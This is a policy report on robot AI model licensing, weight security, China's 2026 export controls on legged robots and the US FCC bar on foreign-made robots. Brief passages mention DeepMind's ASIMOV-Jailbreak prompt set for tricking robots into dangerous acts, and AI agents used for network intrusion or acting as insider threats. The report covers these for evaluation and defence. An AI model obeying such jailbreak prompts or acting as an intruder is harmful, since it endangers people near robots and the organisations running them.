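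The two licences give Nvidia different powers if somebody misuses the model. Under the one it last revised in October 2025, users automatically lose their rights if they disable a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one. They must also follow the rules in Nvidia's *Trustworthy AI*, which forbid unlawful uses such as illegal surveillance. The agreement that Nvidia (2026) issued in April has neither condition, and the company cannot revoke it. Users lose their rights if they sue someone for infringement over the model, and they must obey trade and export law, but Nvidia has few other ways to act against a customer whose conduct it dislikes. In July it put a version of GR00T under these terms, according to Nvidia's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026).

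Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 in November, and its terms were still undecided in the middle of that month, according to *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026). On December 1, Nvidia listed it among its open models.

GR00T 2 also shows how quickly these models are becoming what Righetti and Boulanin call misuse-ready. It learns largely from video of people at work. Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) reports that, across 50 tasks, it succeeded 71 percent of the time after one demonstration per task and 95 percent after five. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that the five demonstrations took under three minutes of robot time and that training then took about half an hour on one gaming graphics card. Nvidia chose tasks on which the model was already known to do well after five demonstrations, so it would probably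 do worse on a task picked at random. Tasks like lighting matches and building toy trucks are also very different from fighting. But many simple jobs that once needed a team of engineers can now be taught to a robot in an afternoon, which makes misuse more likely.

Google's gated release has the same weakness as Boston Dynamics' sale terms, because a buyer Google refuses can go to a rival. In November the American AI company Runway released a 27-billion-parameter robot model, two months after introducing it. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a success rate of 46.2 percent for the model on a standard set of 120 simulated tasks, against 42.9 percent for the nearest rival model it names. Early users ran Runway's model on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a warehouse robot.

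### Guarding weights that stay private

A gate is also worth little if someone can steal the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, described five levels of security according to the attackers that each should usually defeat:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
3. Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a company's own staff.
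4. The routine operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
5. The same agencies when the theft is a top priority.

The lower levels require good ordinary security, such as prompt software updates and strong logins. For the higher levels, a company has to keep very few copies of the weights, give very few people access to them, encrypt them even while the model is running, and have outsiders attack its defences to find weaknesses. RAND's researchers thought that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would require help from governments.

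Robot developers do not publish which level they meet. Tesla's lawsuit over Optimus suggests that the third level is already hard to meet, because the company says its systems let an insider open files he had no reason to see.

Robot models are also small, which makes them easier to steal. π0.7, a recent Physical Intelligence model, has about 4.9 billion parameters, according to figures in The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. At two bytes each, that is roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick and takes less than 15 minutes to send over a 100-megabit line. The largest language models are hundreds of times bigger, so their owners have a much better chance of noticing the traffic than a robot company does.

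Models that run on the robot are even harder to protect because every robot shipped contains a copy. The company then depends on encryption inside a machine that the customer owns and can take apart at leisure.

AI has made RAND's security levels harder to meet. The levels rank attackers by skill, staff and money, but in 2026 AI agents can do much of the work of breaking into a network with little human help. A criminal group that could not have hired fifty good hackers can now run fifty copies of an agent. A company that settled for the third level in 2024 should therefore probably expect some attacks that used to fall under the fourth. Defenders can use the same agents to find their own weaknesses, but they still have to fix them, and the agents do not stop an engineer from taking a bribe. A company that gives AI agents access to its own files also has to monitor them as potential insider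 threats.

The benefit of securing model weights depends on a robot developer's lead over its rivals. Defending weights against a foreign intelligence service makes little sense if a rival will publish an equally good model within months.

### What openness gives in return

Open release lets one laboratory check another's results. In June, Nvidia (2026) announced a standard humanoid for university research that combines a Unitree H2 Plus body and Sharpa's five-fingered hands with Nvidia's computer and open software. ETH Zurich, Stanford and the University of California, San Diego will be among the institutions using it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *NVIDIA's Isaac Gr00t platform gives researchers access to frontier humanoid robotics*, Steve Cousins, who directs Stanford's robotics centre, said, "Robotics moves fastest when researchers can build on open platforms". Nvidia also calls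 the design a more secure foundation, though Unitree's record gives reason to doubt that.

Open releases also help competitors, sometimes against the publisher's interest. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on Gemma 3, a small language model that Google had published, and trained it partly on a public collection of robot recordings. Google reserves its own action models for partners, yet Gemma 3 helped a rival build one. Nvidia has less to lose from releasing its models openly, because it designs them to run on Nvidia chips and any start-up that adopts GR00T is a likely customer for those chips.

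The benefit of open release most relevant to security is outside testing. Along with Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of 1,500 prompts designed to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the model that supervises the robot, resisted 99.5 percent of these attempts, compared with 82 percent for DeepMind's previous reasoning model. UA.News gives 98.8 and 73.5 percent, perhaps for a different part of the test. By either report, the previous model, which is the public one most people can use, failed on roughly a fifth or more of the prompts.

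Anyone can run the same prompts on GR00T or π0.5 and probe the weights directly in ways that DeepMind did not think of. With Gemini Robotics 2.5, only Google and the partners it chooses can do so. As a middle course, developers could give safety researchers access that commercial users do not get, since Righetti and Boulanin's identity checks could admit testers as well as exclude militias.

If a tester finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model, the developer can fix it for every customer at once, as Unitree did when the fault was on its servers. If the flaw is in published weights, the developer can release a corrected version, but the old copies stay in use until their owners replace them, and owners who want to exploit the flaw can keep the old version.

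## China's export licences for legged robots

On November 30, 2026, China's commerce ministry and customs administration extended export controls to legged robots in Announcement No. 63 (2026). From December 29, exporters will need a licence to send certain legged robots, joints, software and know-how abroad. This will let the government block sales that a developer's own software restrictions and contract terms would allow.

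### How an export control works

A company in Hangzhou that wants to sell a quadruped to a copper mine in Chile first checks the robot against China's list of dual-use items. For many items, the list sets technical thresholds, such as a top speed. A robot below every threshold normally needs no licence.

If the robot reaches a limit, the company must tell the commerce ministry who will use it (the end user) and for what (the end use). Mondaq's *China Imposes Export Controls On Lithium-batteries And Artificial Graphite Anode Materials* explains the two main kinds of licence. A single licence covers one export to one end user and lasts up to a year. A general licence covers repeated exports to several end users for up to three years, but only companies with a record of dual-use exports and a sound internal compliance system can get one. Most robot makers will therefore probably have to apply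 for each sale separately at first. A company can ask for an administrative review of a refusal, but the Export Control Law makes the outcome final, so the company can't take the refusal to court.

Whether China allows an export can depend as much on the buyer as on the product. In June 2026 the ministry put ten American entities on its export control list, including Teal Drones and Jaia Robotics (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). It had already tightened the rules for dual-use exports that could strengthen Japan's military (Jiang and Xiong, *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*, 2026). Such measures apply to dual-use items in general, so they should cover the newly listed robots from December 29 without any further decision.

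The law also covers know-how. According to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, controlled items include related technical data, and a Chinese person or company that supplies them to a foreigner counts as exporting them. An engineer who explains a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the Hangzhou office may therefore need a licence. The United States has a similar rule for what it calls deemed exports. Customs officers cannot intercept a conversation, so the state has to deter people from sharing controlled information. Soha's *Trung Quốc bất ngờ 'giữ nghề'* reports that since September, China has been able to stop people who break its technology export rules from leaving the country.

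A robot below the thresholds can still need a licence. Under Article 12 of the Export Control Law, exporters must apply if they know, or ought to know, that an unlisted product could endanger China's national security, help someone build weapons of mass destruction or serve terrorists. Ordinary military use does not trigger this requirement. China's 2023 drone controls were stricter. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes And Updates To Chinese Export Controls In 2023*, they banned exporting drones below the thresholds if the exporter knew or should have known that the drones were for military purposes. The robot notice has no such clause, so a Chinese company could apparently sell an unlisted robot to a foreign army without a licence, unless the sale threatened China's security.

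### The thresholds

The notice defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that moves on one or more legs. It sets separate limits for robots that walk on feet and for wheel-legged robots, which have wheels at the ends of their legs. A robot that reaches any one of the limits needs a licence.

| Property | Robots that walk on feet | Wheel-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load | 80 kg or more with batteries, or 65 kg or more without | Same |
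| Temperature | Works stably at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Can use a radio set or a satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

An ordinary stair is less than 20 centimetres high, so a quadruped that only climbs stairs stays under the 30-centimetre limit. The jumping limit is easier to reach, so a small robot dog that leaps for show might need a licence.

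The notice does not explain how to count the load toward the weight limit. A quadruped that weighs 50 kilograms with its batteries and carries 40 would reach the 80-kilogram limit only if the cargo counts.

The communications limit is also easy to misread in English. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) translates it as "radio or satellite communication capabilities", which could describe any robot with Wi-Fi. The Chinese word translated as "radio", 电台, normally means a radio set, such as the long-range data radios that drone operators use. The narrower meaning is much more likely, because nearly every quadruped has Wi-Fi, so the broader one would make the other six limits almost pointless.

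Exporters whose robots come close to a limit have to state on the customs form that the robot is not a controlled item and give its actual figures. Customs can hold the goods while it questions the exporter. This should catch honest mistakes, which are common. Mondaq's *《两用物项出口管制条例》实施一周年* reviews 201 customs cases published in the year to November 2025, together with some other penalties. Most often, the exporter had declared the goods correctly but had no licence. Some companies had measured a product and believed it was under a limit, but the customs laboratory got a different result. Nearly 70 percent of the fines were below 50,000 yuan, about a sixth of the price of the heavy smelter quadruped that 彭 described. Those cases mostly involved small shipments and no intent to deceive. Fines were much larger for valuable goods and false descriptions.

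### Joints, hands and software

An integrated joint combines a motor, a reducer, a position sensor and drive electronics in a single unit. The notice controls such a joint only if its maximum torque (turning force) exceeds 200 newton-metres, its torque exceeds 100 newton-metres per kilogram of joint, and its maker designed it specially for a robot that the notice controls. A 20-kilogram weight hanging from the end of a metre-long lever produces roughly 200 newton-metres.

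The notice lists "dexterous hand technology", meaning the know-how behind robot hands, but not the hands themselves. A foreign company can apparently keep buying Chinese robot hands, but its supplier would need a licence before sending it the designs.

The hand entry is one of ten kinds of technology on the list. The others are:

- the design of robot arms, flexible joints and sensors
- methods of combining sensor data, controlling movement, making decisions about tasks and finding the way
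- interaction between people and robots
- the coordination of robot swarms.

Exporters also need a licence for four kinds of software: robot operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to the cloud, and systems for collecting data and training models. These entries have no performance threshold and cover software and technology specially designed for "all types" of legged robots. The only exemption is for motion-control technology used in basic research.

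### Are humanoids covered?

News reports conflict on whether China's export controls cover humanoid robots. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, described curbs on some of China's most advanced humanoids, and Soha also wrote that the controls cover large humanoids. AP reported in *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* that finished humanoids "appear to be broadly exempted".

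AP's reading is right. A note under the robot entry exempts one-legged and two-legged robots unless they can be joined to form a controlled robot. For example, two bipeds that could dock and walk as a single heavy quadruped would not be exempt. The exemption has no upper limit on weight or speed, so a two-legged humanoid that weighs 90 kilograms and runs at 25 kilometres an hour falls outside the entry. Humanoids with a wheeled base and no legs don't meet the definition of a legged robot.

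This notice therefore does not require export licences for China's most advanced humanoids themselves, although it is often described that way. Beijing has the power to withhold most of the world's humanoids from foreign buyers, but has not used it here.

The software and technology entries cover humanoids because a humanoid is a type of legged robot. A Chinese company can sell a humanoid to a German university without a licence but may need one to send the university its simulator. Every humanoid also contains an operating system, and the notice has no rule for software installed on an exempt robot. The ministry probably doesn't intend to require a licence for that software, since the exemption would then mean little, but exporters will want written confirmation.

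AI出海与出口管制 describes a dispute among practitioners over whether each update sent to a product abroad is a new export of technology. If it is, Unitree might need a licence to fix security flaws in humanoids it has already sold abroad.

### Four invented products

A 30-kilogram biped that cannot join up with another robot needs no export licence, because the exemption depends on the number of legs rather than on weight or speed. If the customer also wanted the robot's design files or training system, the seller would have to apply for a licence.

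A 12-kilogram quadruped with a satellite link needs a licence, even if it stays under all the other limits. The seller could leave the link out, and the customer could attach a satellite terminal after delivery. Boston Dynamics has the same problem with hardware that customers add to Spot.

An 85-kilogram wheel-legged robot with four legs needs a licence because of its weight alone. A two-legged version is probably exempt, since the note applies to both the walking and the wheel-legged entries. But the note refers to "two-footed" robots, which may not include machines with wheels for feet, so it would be prudent for an exporter to ask the ministry before shipping.

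A joint sold alone that produces 250 newton-metres and weighs 2 kilograms delivers 125 newton-metres per kilogram, which meets both numerical thresholds for control. At 3 kilograms it would deliver only 83 and need no licence. The lighter joint needs a licence only if its maker designed it specially for a controlled robot, such as a fast quadruped. If the maker designed it for a humanoid, it can be exported without one. The same joint could therefore need a licence or not, depending on what the company's engineers intended, and the company holds most of the evidence about that.

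### What Western lists control instead

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States, Britain and most EU members, on which arms and dual-use goods to control. China is not a member. The members agree on common lists, and each government then issues licences under its own law. The EU, British and American lists all carry the Wassenaar entry for robots under the same code, 2B007. It covers robots made for three extreme settings:

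- places where munitions might explode, if the robot is specially designed to meet the safety standards for them
- places with intense radiation, if the robot can take a dose of more than 5,000 gray, around a thousand times what would usually kill a person
- altitudes above 30,000 metres, about three times as high as airliners fly.

The three lists also have a stricter nuclear entry for robots that handle high explosives or withstand ten times as much radiation. Separate military lists cover robots specially designed for military use.

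Almost every commercial legged robot falls outside 2B007. A standard Spot, Unitree's B2 and Tesla's Optimus are not designed for the settings the entry covers. ANYbotics sells a quadruped certified for oil and gas sites with explosive atmospheres, but that certification concerns gas, not munitions, so 2B007 probably does not cover this robot either. The lists also define a robot as a mechanism for manipulating things, so a quadruped without an arm arguably does not count as one, even if it is useful for scouting.

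| Product | Covered by the Western entry 2B007? | Covered by the Chinese notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped that runs at 22 km/h | No | Yes |
| Light quadruped with a satellite link | No | Yes |
| Finished two-legged humanoid | No | No |
| Training software designed for humanoids | No | Yes |
| Radiation-hardened arm for a nuclear plant | Yes | No, because it has no legs |

Western governments have other ways to stop a sale. A robot may need a licence because of who is buying it or because it contains a listed part, such as a high-grade thermal camera. Sanctions on Russia also cover far more goods than 2B007 does. Where none of these restrictions applies, an American company can export a very capable quadruped with little formality.

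The Western approach controls robots by the setting they are built for, while China's controls them by how well they move, which is closer to what a soldier would want from them. But performance limits become outdated as robots improve. The Wassenaar entry used to cover robots that could analyse a three-dimensional scene in real time, but the members dropped that part, which would now cover a large share of the world's ordinary robots. A top speed of 20 kilometres an hour may be just as ordinary in a few years, and China would then have to raise its limits or require licences for robots that anyone can buy elsewhere.

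### Why Beijing acted

The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the items were controlled because they could have military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The spokesperson added that the controls followed international practice and helped China meet its non-proliferation obligations. The ministry promised to approve applications that meet the rules, and had notified in advance the governments with which it holds regular export-control talks. Licences and technical thresholds are normal practice, but controlling walking robots by their speed is new, and no treaty obliges China to do it.

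The humanoid exemption fits the military explanation poorly. The Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping said that humanoids could carry supplies in battle or become lethal weapons, according to Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026). Chinese defence companies are also speeding up research into military humanoids, according to September reporting by Reuters cited in its *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*. However, AP links the exemption to humanoids' limited potential for military use, and Rui Ma, the founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told AP that quadrupeds and wheel-legged robots usually move better outdoors than humanoids.

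Another reading is that China was responding to the American market ban of July. The Straits Times called the notice a "tit-for-tat move". China's commerce ministry had complained at the time that the American rule claimed not to discriminate but in substance suppressed Chinese companies (MOFCOM, 2026, translated by the newsletter Sinocism). The timing also fits, as CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* notes that Donald Trump was due to host Xi Jinping in Miami two weeks after the announcement.

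The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because Beijing had already retaliated in other ways. *准入式贸易管控* (Jiang, Xiong and Ye, 2026) reports that by mid-August China had responded to the American regulator's actions with a series of matching countermeasures. A week after the American ban, the ministry tightened controls on exports of drone-related items to the United States, according to a trade digest from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. That measure applied only to the United States, whereas the robot notice applies to every country and does not cover the finished humanoids that get most of the attention in Washington.

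The contents of the notice are better evidence of its purpose than its date. It controls simulators, training systems and human-robot interaction technology for every legged robot, regardless of performance. Beijing would have had little reason to go that far if it mainly wanted to keep scouting machines away from foreign armies, but these are the technologies it would protect to keep Chinese manufacturers ahead while they continue to sell finished humanoids abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AP that the controls seem designed to allow ordinary sales while securing high-performance robots, core components and software. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that China is "systematically identifying and controlling technologies" in which its firms play a key role. China had recently restricted tunnel-boring machines and,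 before that, rare earths.

These motives can coexist. Licensing is also useful in negotiations, because the ministry can speed up or slow down approvals without changing the rule.

### What analysts expect

Unitree's shares fell by more than 8 percent the day after the announcement, and UBTech's fell by more than 3 percent. UBTech said the rules did not directly affect its business. Citi analysts thought that UBTech could manage because it sells most of its humanoids in China, but that Unitree could be among the firms hit hardest.

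Ma expects a smaller effect on Unitree because many of its quadrupeds are small, light models for research. But Unitree's industrial quadruped, the B2, exceeds the new speed limit according to the company's published figures, CNA reports. The United States still allows imports of the B2 because its regulator authorised the model before the July ban, according to 聯合新聞網. The Chinese government may therefore now block B2 sales that the US government permits. Unitree earned 13 percent of its revenue in the United States in the latest period its prospectus covers, though most of that presumably came from cheaper models.

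Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told AP that some makers might not be able to sell their best robots abroad and might move production overseas to get around the rules. But to build a controlled quadruped in Malaysia or Mexico, a Chinese company would have to send over its control software, joint designs and engineers' know-how, and the software and technology entries cover much of that. Moving production may therefore only replace a licence for each robot with a licence for the factory's technology.

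American robot makers may have more to lose from the joint rule than from the limits on finished robots. A set of actuators for a humanoid cost about $22,000 from Chinese suppliers in 2025 and $58,000 on average from elsewhere, according to Morgan Stanley figures in UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026). Tesla uses many Chinese parts in Optimus. Read literally, the rule does not cover joints designed for humanoids, and Citi saw no immediate effect on China's humanoid supply chain. But the ministry decides what "specially designed" means. If it read the phrase broadly, a foreign humanoid maker could have its joints held at customs during a dispute over a supplier's intentions, or have to pay over two and a half times as much for non-Chinese ones.

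### The October draft on AI

Besides its dual-use list, China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to this catalogue, 23 of them in AI, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The AI entries concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Xinhua reports that the draft, which also covers biomedical and solar technologies, would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. For example, it would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code and require permission to export AI that helps find software flaws. The comment period ended on November 15, and CNA expects a final version soon.

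Until then, companies must register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad. Registration is also required when the technology's owner comes under foreign control, so a buyer can't avoid the rule by acquiring the whole company. The AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open-source releases and licensing abroad within a week of the announcement, according to an account run by the state broadcaster, cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

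The draft would exclude technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and new open-source releases would get automatic licences. The robot notice has no exclusion for published software. It also controls the machines themselves, whereas the draft does not cover products made with the listed technologies, according to ministry answers reprinted by IT之家.

The ministry's answers affect robots with trained models inside. Installing a restricted large model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it over the internet or running a lightweight version on a device would not. Under the draft, a Chinese company could therefore keep a model on its own servers and use it to steer robots in Europe without a permit.

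The robot notice covers technology for controlling movement and deciding on tasks, but only if it is specially designed for legged robots. A robot foundation model that can run a factory arm, a delivery cart and a humanoid is not specially designed for legs. Unless the model is large enough to fall under the draft's entries for large models, it could leave China without a licence under either rule, and an engineer abroad could then adapt it to a quadruped.

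## The US bar on new foreign-made robots

On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) closed the US market to new models of foreign-made mobile robots. The FCC, which regulates radio, television and telephone services, acted without a vote in Congress, four months before China announced its export licences. The bar applies to robots from Sweden and South Korea as well as China, and to robots that American companies build abroad.

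### How a radio regulator came to block robots

The White House convened a group of agencies with national security expertise, which on July 27 sent the FCC a written determination that foreign-produced advanced robots posed an unacceptable risk to national security and to the safety of Americans. The FCC did not make this judgment itself. *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the group as "unnamed".

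Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, such a determination obliges the FCC to act, and its public notice concluded that it was "required" to put the robots on its Covered List (FCC, 2026). The list began in 2021 with equipment from named Chinese companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products, first drones and then consumer routers. It added power inverters, which convert current for solar panels and batteries, on the same day as robots.

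Equipment on the Covered List cannot get an FCC equipment authorization, which nearly every device that emits radio waves needs before anyone can import, market or sell it in the United States. Authorization is normally a routine technical step. Applicants must now certify that their robots are not on the list.

This division of labour makes the decision hard to challenge, because the FCC issues the ban but other agencies weighed the evidence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026) warns that anyone who sued would have to contend with the statute and the courts' usual caution about national security, and advises companies to focus on applying for an exemption.

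### Which robots the bar covers

A robot falls under the bar if it meets all four parts of a definition:

- It can move or navigate on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator, following commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, movement, data collection or remote operation.

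The software, which includes model weights, can run on the robot or on a distant server. Sidley notes in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from, not the software. An American-built robot could therefore run a Chinese robot foundation model without falling under the bar.

Ordinary Wi-Fi easily exceeds the definition's minimum connection speed. Keeping a robot offline does not exempt it, because the definition depends on what the robot's hardware can do, not how the owner uses it. Only a robot without a fast enough network component would fall outside the definition.

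The definition excludes road vehicles with network connections, rail vehicles, underwater vehicles, medical devices, fixed industrial robots, and drones, which have their own entry on the list. The exclusion for fixed robots is the largest, because most industrial robots stay in one place. The bar does cover an arm on a mobile base. It may also cover a warehouse vehicle that only follows a predefined path, according to FCC guidance of August 20 described in Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

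The bar deliberately covers household robots. Sidley reports that part of the evidence for it was a 2026 security flaw that exposed camera feeds and interior maps from thousands of these robots.

### Models already on sale

The bar applies only to new models. Shops can still import and sell any robot the FCC authorized before July 28, and owners can keep using theirs, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Unitree's G1 humanoid is among the models still on sale. The bar also covers models that were ready to ship on that date but lacked authorization.

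These older robots can still receive security patches because the FCC suspended a rule that would have blocked them. The rule, which took effect in December 2025, stops makers from modifying products on the Covered List, even products the FCC had already authorized. The agency suspended it for robots on the day it listed them. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least January 1, 2029. Hardware changes need a separate waiver, and the agency granted the first one for a robot in October, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

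The robots with the best-documented flaws therefore stay on the market. The interagency group cited two flaws that match what researchers found in Unitree's older models. Owners of those models benefit from the waiver only if Unitree writes the patches, and it has been slow to do so. If Unitree fixed the flaws in a new model, it could not sell that model in the United States without an exemption.

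The bar also leaves the federal government free to buy and use foreign robots. A federal agency could in principle buy a new Chinese quadruped that a private factory could not, although other rules, such as the Pentagon's ban on direct contracts with Unitree, limit some purchases.

### Place of production, not nationality

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules, which the government wrote for its own purchasing. To qualify, the robot must be made in a US factory, and American components must account for more than 65 percent of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. The company's ownership makes no difference, as four hypothetical cases show.

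| Maker | Where it builds the robot | American share of component cost | Does the bar apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Mexico | 80% | Yes |
| American | Texas | 56% | Yes |
| German | Germany, with no Chinese parts | 10% | Yes |
| Chinese-owned | Ohio | 70% | No |

The Pentagon's purchasing rules treat parts from certain allied countries much like American ones. The FCC's measure does not, so a Japanese motor counts against a robot as much as a Chinese one. A company that replaces Chinese motors with Japanese ones therefore gains nothing under the measure.

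Suppose the Texas company builds a humanoid with $28,000 of American parts and imports only the actuators. With a Chinese set at $22,000, the parts cost $50,000 in total and the domestic share is 56 percent. If the company switches to a $58,000 set from an ally, the total rises to $86,000 and the domestic share falls to 33 percent. Both robots fail the test, and the one without Chinese parts fails by more. To pass with imported actuators, the company would need a set costing at most about $15,000.

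The two actuator prices are Morgan Stanley estimates for 2025, reported by UA.News. They fit the bank's estimates for all of a humanoid's parts, which *Humanoid Buy #2*, from the investor newsletter Trader Joe (2026), gives as about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them. On those figures, actuators make up 48 percent of the cost with Chinese suppliers and 45 percent without them, both within the range of 40 to 60 percent in McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. The $28,000 of American parts is a generous assumption, because China also supplies most of the batteries, laser sensors and motor controllers that robot makers use.

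The company could pass more cheaply by mixing suppliers. If American actuators also cost $58,000 a set, it could buy a seventh of its actuators in the US and the rest from China. Its American parts would then cost about $36,300 out of $55,100, or 66 percent. In a robot with 28 equally priced actuators, four would be American and 24 Chinese. From 2029, almost a third would have to be American. Because the test measures cost, one expensive American part can count for more than several cheap Chinese ones, and a robot could pass while still depending on China for most of its actuators.

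Lawyers also disagree about whether the 65 percent test applies to every robot. The Buy American rules waive it when the government buys goods already on the commercial market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026) argues that this waiver covers only government purchases and so cannot help a company seeking an FCC authorization. The foundation, a Washington think tank that supports the bar, wants the FCC to confirm this. If the waiver did apply, a robot already selling widely might only need to be assembled in the United States.

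### Conditional Approval

A company whose robot fails the test can ask for a Conditional Approval, which exempts a robot or a class of robots from the Covered List. Only the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, can grant one for robots. The Department of Homeland Security can also grant them for drones, routers and inverters. The FCC only forwards the paperwork and announces the decision.

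The application resembles a national security investigation more than a product test. The company must disclose:

- every owner with 5 percent or more, the nationality of its directors and executives, and any foreign government funding or influence
- a full list of parts with each one's country of origin, and the origin of the robot's design and software
- its dependence on each country for parts, its sole suppliers and its back-up plans
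- why it does not already make the robot in the United States.

The applicant must also submit a dated plan to start or expand American manufacturing, stating how much it will invest, how many people it expects to hire and how many square feet of factory space it will add. A named person or office then reports progress to the Pentagon every quarter. A corporate officer must certify the application, and a company that knowingly breaks the terms or misleads the government loses its approval and can never apply again.

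Applications are due by January 1, 2028, and require a company to hand over its most sensitive commercial information, including details that it would treat as trade secrets. The Pentagon has no deadline for answering applications. Its decisions are final unless it chooses to reopen them, and Squire Patton Boggs notes that the guidance describes no administrative appeal.

### Who has been approved

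The Pentagon approved its first two robot makers in September, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports that five more had been approved by October 23.

| Company | Based in | Exempted robots | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husqvarna | Sweden | Robotic lawn mowers | September 9 |
| ANSCER Robotics | India | Mobile robots for warehouses and factories | September 18 |
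| Matic Robots | California | A floor cleaner and its dock | October |
| Volley Automation | Colorado | Guided vehicles and mobile robots | October |
| Vulcan Robotics | New York | The Sourccey mobile platform | October |
| Haystack Robotics | Oregon | The Violet AI robot | October |
| T-Robotics | South Korea | All its guided vehicles | October |

On October 30 the FCC announced exemptions for nine more drones, robots and inverters, according to the National Law Review (2026). The exempted devices included automated systems for moving materials.

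All seven companies in the table promised to manufacture in the United States. Their approvals have no expiry date, but each lasts only as long as the company keeps to its plan and the product passes updated vetting. Four of the seven are American, and a robot that met the domestic test would not have needed an exemption, so the bar affects American start-ups too.

None of the seven is Chinese, and Steptoe describes none of their robots as a humanoid or a quadruped, so the approvals so far give little indication of how the Pentagon would treat the machines that worried it most. The consultant Georg Stieler told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished as KrASIA's *US robot curbs lay bare industry's dependence on Chinese parts*, that it was unclear whether Chinese companies had any "genuine route" to approval or whether the process would work as an exception for allies. Experience with the earlier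 bar on routers suggests the second, as a person familiar with those exemptions told Nikkei Asia that the government had rarely offered them for products made in China.

### Security or protection

The interagency group gave three main reasons for the bar: outsiders could hijack networked robots, foreign governments could use the data they collect, and the United States could come to depend on foreign suppliers. Critics say the real purpose is to shield American companies from competition, and IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* reports the charge of "market protectionism".

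The bar is a poor remedy for hijacking, the best-documented risk, because its definition of a covered robot contains no security standard. An American company could put the same encryption key in every robot it sells and still pass, while a Swiss company with excellent security would need the Pentagon's permission.

The argument is stronger when the threat is the maker, which can change a robot's behaviour with an update. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly argues that requiring data to stay in the United States would not stop a maker from disabling robots or taking control of them. The determination on power inverters cites a case in which a foreign manufacturer, after a dispute with a distributor, remotely switched off inverters it had already sold.

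If the maker is the threat, the rule should depend on who controls the software, but it does not. A Chinese-owned factory in Ohio could have its software written in Hangzhou and never have to answer the Pentagon's questions about ownership, which apply only to companies that fail the domestic test. The government might still be able to act under other laws, such as those that let it review foreign investments.

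The Commerce Department's earlier rule on connected cars is narrower, applying to vehicles and parts with a link to China or Russia, and it takes effect in stages by model year. The robot bar took effect at once and covers every country, although Squire Patton Boggs observes that the evidence behind it is mostly about China.

The worldwide scope makes more sense if the main aim is to reduce dependence on imports. Beijing's new export licences show that a government can interrupt the supply of robots and parts. But the bar does not cover actuators or batteries sold separately, and the mixed set of actuators shows how a company could comply and still depend on imports. Peter Cowhey, a former FCC official, told Nikkei Asia that nothing in the measure helps companies move from Chinese products to American ones, and called it "an incoherent policy of forcing import substitution". Stieler similarly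 told The Robot Report that "excluding foreign products is not the same as building a competitive industrial base".

Good evidence supports the charge of protectionism. American robot makers lobbied for months for action against cheap Chinese humanoids, according to Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms*. The conditions of approval are stronger evidence. The Swedish company Husqvarna could lose its exemption if it falls behind on its building plan, even though a late factory opening would not make its lawn mowers a spying risk. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bar, calls it primarily a security measure but welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates.

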